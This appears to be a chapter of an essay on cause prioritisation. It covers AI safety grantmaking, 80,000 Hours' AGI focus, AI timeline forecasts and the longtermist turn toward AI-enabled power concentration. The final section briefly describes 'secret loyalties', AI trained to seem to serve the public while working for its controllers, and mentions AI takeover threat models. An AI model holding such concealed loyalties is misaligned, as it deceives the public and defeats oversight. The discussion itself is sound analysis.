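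### The criticism of informal decisions

In June 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a long criticism of five major AI safety funders. They were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy. All five had declined to support his group, which was closing for lack of money.

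He had counted three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. Among the funders' own staff, he had counted about four people with research backgrounds for every one from advocacy. He thought that grantmakers favoured research because they understood it better and because some of the researchers were their friends. As far as he could find, none of the grantmakers had done that job outside effective altruism. With so little feedback on their grants, they also couldn't learn much from their mistakes.

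His remedy was a written rubric with a set number of points for each criterion. He had spent five years refereeing grants for homelessness services, where a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and everyone could see the results. He wanted AI safety funders to use a similar system, but with the freedom to overrule the scores if they wrote down why.

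His main evidence was the rejections. Open Philanthropy praised his group's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record too weak, without giving a score or a standard for comparison. Longview said only that it knew of more promising options than its donors could fund. One of Tallinn's recommenders admitted relying mainly on the opinions of people in Washington.

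A brief rejection letter doesn't prove that the decision was careless. But the critic sent the funders a draft, and he says none of their corrections affected his main point. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund also told him that the fund had no shared written criteria, and doubted that any well-functioning fund did. The homelessness programme shows that some funders do use written criteria, though not that these would work as well for AI safety.

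### The funders' answers

One grantmaker feared that applicants would game a scoring rubric. If it rewarded meetings with congressional staff, for example, advocates could arrange hundreds of useless ones. The critic replied that a funder can also score the quality of the meetings, and that restaurants don't make food less safe by cleaning their kitchens for an inspector. This reply is good when the criteria are closely connected to the goal, as clean kitchens are to safe food. But nobody knows how closely a well-attended meeting in Congress is connected to the risk of an AI catastrophe.

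Another answer is that the estimates are too hard to make reliably. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested comparing projects by the "microdooms" they avert, each being a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. He later decided that, because of this difficulty, funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement.

Our donor's $1 million would have to avert 0.03 microdooms to match the nets, and the earlier estimates range from 0.001 (Lewis) to 0.33 (Lifland). If careful people disagree that much about the whole field, an estimate for one small advocacy group will probably be even less reliable. Writing down such estimates would still let a funder notice if it was assuming that a research grant would avert ten times as many microdooms as a campaign, and ask why.

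The Long-Term Future Fund also said that it deliberately chose managers with different principles. The manager in charge of an application scored it from −5 to +5, other managers could add scores, and in 2023 the fund paid for projects that averaged above 2.9. Averaging several scores reduces the effect of one person's whims, but if all the managers share a preference for research, it doesn't correct that preference.

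In its letter, Open Philanthropy gave a more specific reason for the shortage of advocacy grants. Donations to American non-profits that can lobby freely get less favourable tax treatment, so it had less money available for them and set a higher standard. Parikh's account of the closure supports this. He wrote that unusual grants, including some for work close to policy and advocacy, had created legal and reputational risks for the fund's parent organisation, and that over time these risks had affected what he was willing to consider. Legal obstacles, which a rubric can't remove, may explain part of the imbalance that the critic blamed on familiarity.

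The ratio of three researchers to one advocate doesn't by itself show bias, since the best ratio could be higher or lower. The critic also argued that if funders can't estimate a project's value even roughly, they should fund every plausible project in the best category, which he took to be advocacy. But ranking the categories requires the same kind of estimate. Tallinn's next round also shows that a panel without a common rubric can support advocacy. The panel recommended $2.9 million, about 9 percent of the total, for three groups that campaign on AI policy (the AI Policy Institute, Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety's action fund).

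### What a rubric would correct and what it would miss

Written criteria would help most by making funding decisions more consistent. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for its AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks, but its letter to the Center for AI Policy touched on only about half of them. Scoring every applicant on all six would make it harder to excuse a weakness in a familiar research group and hold the same weakness against an unfamiliar applicant. Written criteria would also let applicants see early if they were unlikely to qualify. The critic said he might never have spent $2 million building his organisation if he had known what the funders expected.

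The cost is a weak objection for the largest funders. The critic calculated that Open Philanthropy could spend $600,000 a year on designing and explaining its criteria, about half a percent of what it gave to AI governance. At a small fund run by part-time staff, the same work might take much of the time they have for reading applications.

A rubric wouldn't settle how to compare research with advocacy, because the result depends on the weights. Take a research group that scores 9 out of 10 for expertise and 4 for political influence, and an advocacy group that scores 4 and 8:

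| Weights | Research group | Advocacy group |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise 60%, influence 40% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Expertise 40%, influence 60% | 6.0 | 6.4 |

Grantmakers who prefer research could choose the first set of weights, perhaps without noticing that their preference influenced the choice. Publishing the weights would at least give advocates something specific to dispute.

Scoring by points also suits projects that resemble earlier ones. The Long-Term Future Fund valued unusual projects, and EA Funds expects most of the new fund's grants to achieve little or nothing, with a few large successes justifying the rest. Funders using a checklist that rewards a long track record would reject many of these applicants. They could allow for this by scoring new projects separately or letting one manager approve a few grants despite low scores.

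Recording predictions would show which grantmakers understand the projects they are judging, which neither a rubric nor unaided judgement does. Longview says that the grants it recommends to donors come with numerical forecasts of their results. A funder could make the same kind of forecast for borderline applications, including those it rejects, and check a year later whether the research appeared, the bill changed or the trainee found a job in the field. These checks wouldn't measure how much safer the projects made anyone.

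The Transformative AI Fund plans to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why, and it has agreed to an outside evaluation. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* schedules the evaluation for early 2027, less than a year after the fund opened. By then an evaluator could check how the fund chooses grants and whether it answers applicants promptly, but a fund that relies on a few rare successes may not have had one yet.

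## 80,000 Hours' focus on AI and the case for keeping other causes

In March 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its new work on helping people work on advanced AI, and would do little or no research into careers in other causes. It had long advised people on a wide range of problems, so some readers took the decision to mean that there was no longer any need to compare causes.

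People who think AI has settled the comparison between causes may mean only that work on AI does more good than anything else. In that case, they still have to estimate what the next dollar or career achieves. Or they may mean that AI makes other work nearly worthless, because it will soon either solve the world's other problems or kill everyone. Only this second claim would make comparing causes unnecessary.

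### What 80,000 Hours changed

80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains the decision. The organisation thought it plausible that companies would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments hadn't yet settled the laws for AGI, so people could still influence those laws, and few people were working on the risks. Internally, the organisation used "AGI" for a system at least as good as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

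AI had been at the top of its list of problems since 2016, so the ranking didn't change. The change was in how much attention everything else would get. Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, described the plans in a comment that April:

| Programme | Plan |
|---|---|
| Podcast | About 80% of episodes on AI, up from about 40% |
| Website | New articles mostly on making AI go well, with older articles left online |
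| Career advice | Still open to people interested in other leading problems, but harder for them to get |
| Job board | Fewer jobs outside AI, chosen with more help from evaluators such as GiveWell |
| Headhunting | Only for AI, as before |

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among the core problems in its website menu.

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours also removed "global priorities research", the study of how to compare causes, from its list of problems. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) gives clarity as the main reason, since this research is a way of choosing between problems and not a problem itself. The organisation still considered the research very important, but one critic accused it of "effectively saying the analysis is done". Koehler, who leads the organisation's work on its website, replied that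 people have always needed some intermediate goal to aim at on the way to doing good.

That is a reasonable defence of having a goal, but somebody still has to check that the goal is the right one. The organisation's case for AI depends on a general comparison between problems. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, its co-founder Benjamin Todd still recommends looking for problems that are big, solvable and neglected. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that only about 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI. If that number grows a lot, another problem could rank higher on the same test.

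### Objections to the decision

Many people who replied to the version that 80,000 Hours (2025) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that AI was the top priority but disliked the decision to focus on it. One worked on AI full-time and was mostly persuaded of strong longtermism. He still thought there was too much uncertainty about the top cause for a central organisation to choose only one, especially if the organisation attracts people through a general interest in doing good. He also cited a survey in which about 30 percent of effective altruists said they wouldn't have joined a movement that didn't focus on their top cause.

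A student organiser at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice. Neel Nanda thought the change was an improvement, because an adviser with strong views about where people should end up ought to be open about them.

Another objection was that the organisation had no clear plan for reversing the decision. It promised to look for signs that the new focus was failing, but the announcement didn't specify any. untanglerfish, a forum user, suggested that it commit in advance to returning to its broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated sum or models hadn't passed a stated test by 2030. This would have made the decision easier to judge later.

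The discussion also returned to whether the case for prioritising AI risk depends on longtermism, with much the same arguments as in 2022. Koehler thought the risks were high enough that the case did not rely on tiny probabilities, but said that putting them first "may require caring some about potential future beings".

### Whether AI makes other work worthless

Researchers at Rethink Priorities examined the stronger claim in 2025, after hearing it from potential funders and from people who had begun to doubt their own work outside AI. They found three versions of it:

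- AI that does what people want will soon solve malaria, factory farming and most other problems.
- AI that doesn't do what people want will kill everyone, so nothing else will have mattered.
- AI will change the world so much that present plans will be useless, so it is better to save money and wait.

Each version depends on the same three conditions. Nearly all of the future's value must depend on how the arrival of advanced AI goes, with other causes having little effect of their own. Making AI go well must therefore be the only useful aim. Direct work on AI, such as safety research, must be the only way to achieve it.

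The researchers doubted that even very capable AI would remove the need for other work, because many problems aren't caused mainly by a lack of knowledge. Effective treatments for HIV already exist, but patients lose access when governments stop paying for them. They cited an estimate that political failures of this kind will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. Similarly, AI might invent cheap cultured meat, but meat producers would use AI too, and a system that follows most people's current wishes might make factory farms more efficient. A reader replied that AI could also speed up construction of new food factories, so the change might take only a couple of years. The researchers agreed that construction wasn't the main obstacle, but they still expected social and legal resistance.

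They answered the extinction version by arguing that a risk has to be very high before it removes most of the value of other work. If humanity has a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, work on poverty or animal welfare will still have been worthwhile in that 90 percent of cases. A nuclear war would also make most present projects pointless, yet few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing one.

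People have overestimated before how completely a technology would change the world. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy still mattered. AI may turn out differently, but the example is a good reason to expect some older work to keep its value. Following the advice to wait would also weaken other fields, because experienced people leave when funding stops. And if the future is too unpredictable to plan health programmes, the same may be true of AI safety research.

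The remaining condition fails if work on other causes helps AI go well. For instance, disease monitoring and international cooperation on pandemics could be useful in an AI crisis.

These are strong objections to the claim that other work is worthless. As one reader pointed out, they are much weaker against the claim that AI should come first, because people who prioritise AI mostly think it is more important than other causes, not that it makes them useless. The researchers deliberately did not address whether AI should come first. Bed nets could keep nearly all their value and still be the wrong choice for our donor if AI research did five times as much good.

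Another reader suggested a more moderate claim, that AI reduces the value of other causes by 50 to 90 percent. With a 70 percent reduction, nets that would otherwise be twice as good as AI research are only 0.6 times as good, and the donor should switch. Nets that would otherwise be five times as good are still 1.5 times as good. A reduction of this size changes the donor's choice only if the causes were close to begin with, so the donor has to know how they compared before the reduction.

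### Nets and the arrival of advanced AI

Malaria nets are a useful test because they work quickly. Suppose the donor's $1 million pays for nets that reach people a year from now and prevent 80 deaths in each of the next three years, or 240 in total. Each child saved would live another 60 years.

Suppose also that advanced AI arrives on a particular date and either kills everyone or ends malaria immediately. Ending malaria so fast is unrealistic, but it gives the stronger claim its best chance. The table shows how much of the nets' value remains, measured in years of life:

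| When advanced AI arrives | No chance that it kills everyone | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 years | 33% | 30% | 17% |
| In 5 years | 100% | 90% | 52% |
| In 25 years | 100% | 94% | 69% |

If AI arrives in two years, most of the nets are still in use when malaria disappears, so two-thirds of their benefit is lost. If it arrives in five years, the nets have already provided their protection, and the main loss comes from the chance that the children they saved will die in the catastrophe. Even with a 50 percent chance of extinction, the nets keep about half their value.

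Advanced AI is more likely to make slow projects obsolete than quick ones. A 20-year plan to improve a country's hospitals, for example, could be obsolete before it was finished. A donor who expects advanced AI soon therefore has reason to prefer quick health projects to slow ones, whether or not the donor also funds AI safety.

### Forecasts late in 2026

Forecasters still disagree by decades, partly because they are predicting different things.

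The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the project said its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

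One of its methods is simple enough to work through. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast. He expects the gain above normal speed to double every five months, and an automated coder to correspond to about 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The result changes with the starting figure:

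| Present speed | Basis | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times normal | Top of the range in a METR study, which METR thinks is too low | Spring 2029 |
| 2 times normal | Kokotajlo's estimate | Spring 2028 |
| 4 times normal | A survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate it | Autumn 2027 |

If the gain doubled every ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's starting figure would give a date of early 2030. The group's other two methods give dates similar to his, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all of them, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced such choices. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model's forecast was too certain and put the chance of an automated coder at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. All these forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so deliberate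 pauses would delay the dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts and superforecasters about a much more demanding milestone. It defines AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

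The gap between 2028 and 2050 therefore overstates the disagreement, since AI could replace programmers long before it outperformed every lawyer and manager. But different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that most of the panel's earlier forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

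Recent results give some reason to think the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. In spring 2026 its members forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answers were between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached three hours and six minutes. However, the AI Futures Project calculated that progress was only 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its scenario, *AI 2027*. Neither result shows when AI will be able to do every kind of office work or end malaria.

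### A short forecast and a long one

For a donor who counts only present people, the same reduction in risk is about four times as valuable if the danger falls within ten years as if it is spread evenly over a century, because people would have more years left to lose. The value of bed nets falls by much less than a factor of four unless AI arrives almost immediately or is very likely to kill everyone.

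A short forecast can also make the research less effective, because slow projects such as training programmes may not produce results in time. Coefficient Giving faces this difficulty too. The donor would have to choose faster projects, and there may be fewer good ones.

The effect of timing is also small compared with other uncertainties. Lifland's assumption about how much risk a dollar removes is more than 300 times as favourable as Lewis's. The factor of four from timing can decide the choice between nets and research if their costs per life are already close, but the donor still has to judge which of those assumptions to believe.

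Whether a slower project is worth funding can depend on which AI forecast is used. Suppose a health programme will start to help people in 2035, and that advanced AI would make it unnecessary. On the panel's figures, the programme has more than an 80 percent chance of starting to help before that happens. On Halstead's figures, the chance is only about 20 percent if AI transforms medicine soon after it replaces programmers.

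### From extinction to concentrated power

Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon have also changed which dangers longtermists worry about. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a shift in concern towards outcomes that most people would survive, such as a small group using AI to seize lasting control. The 2025 update by 80,000 Hours had already placed AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list. One concern was "secret loyalties", where people train an AI system to appear to serve the public while it works for whoever controls it.

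Hutchinson suggested several reasons for the change. Language models understand human wishes better than many researchers expected, so an AI system with completely alien goals seems less likely. AI has also improved slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to use it, but perhaps too fast for governments to respond. And she thought the US government was in a worse state than people had expected, with less respect for the separation of powers. She was wary of following fashion, though, because concern about tyranny appeals to more of the public than concern about extinction, which might lead people to emphasise it whether or not it is the greater danger.

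William MacAskill went further in his reply, which gave quick personal estimates. He put the chance that humanity would survive an AI takeover until after 2100 at over 50 percent, and perhaps 80 percent or more. Keeping some people alive would take a tiny fraction of the Solar System's resources, so an AI might do so for even a slight reason. He put the chance that an event this century would prevent life on Earth from ever spreading to the stars at below 1 percent, but the chance that one would meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation at above 50 percent.

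If MacAskill is right, the short argument that AI risk matters because everyone could die is much weaker. If humanity survived in 80 percent of the cases where it permanently lost power, Carlsmith's original estimate of a 5 percent chance of such a loss would imply only about a 1 percent chance of extinction. The danger might still be enormous, but a donor would have to explain why losing power would be so bad if people survived.

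Suppose a permanent dictatorship made everyone's life a fifth worse. Someone with 32.5 years left, the average in Lewis's model, would lose the equivalent of 6.5 years of life. For a donor who counts only people now alive, preventing this is worth a fifth as much as preventing their deaths. The donor would treat the dictatorship as comparable to extinction only if they thought it would be much worse than that, or if they also counted people born later who would live under it.

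If later people count, the harm depends mainly on how long the regime would last. With ten billion lives per century, it would do as much harm each century as the loss of two billion whole lives. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year would last about a century on average. To last a million years on average, it would need a yearly chance of about one in a million. Hutchinson doubts that people can predictably affect anything for so long. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died naturally, and new technology has often upset the balance of power. AI might remove the first limit if it made rulers immortal, but it could also bring many new upheavals.

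Even if an outcome would last, the effect of causing or preventing it also depends on what would have happened otherwise. A commenter on Hutchinson's post drew a comparison with the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens. Even if the ban lasts forever, he thought, the campaign for it probably brought it forward by only three to ten years, so the campaign's effect is limited to those years. Preventing a dictatorship has an astronomical effect only if the dictatorship would otherwise have lasted and another one doesn't soon take its place. Another commenter made Thorstad's point that the effect of preventing extinction is similarly limited if later risks stay high. Space settlement might make survival permanent, but it might do the same for a particular set of rulers or values.

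Evidence of how far priorities have changed is limited. At a meeting on existential security in February 2026, MacAskill asked people where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. The 16 who answered ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first, power-seeking AI second and biological risks fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. He also estimated that AI safety still received 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as work on concentrated power. This gap is a reason to look for neglected projects, though it doesn't show that they would work.

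80,000 Hours was also unsure how much attention power grabs deserved. It thought they might deserve more than AI takeover because so few people worked on them, but also that they might not be a large additional problem if people dealt with the other risks. *New 80k problem profile*, a post about its page on extreme power concentration, says the writer's most persuasive reason for thinking the outcome would be bad was a mixture of common sense and aesthetics. Common sense is enough for most people to oppose a permanent dictatorship, but a donor choosing between preventing one and buying nets also has to estimate how likely it is, how long it would last and how much $1 million would reduce the danger.
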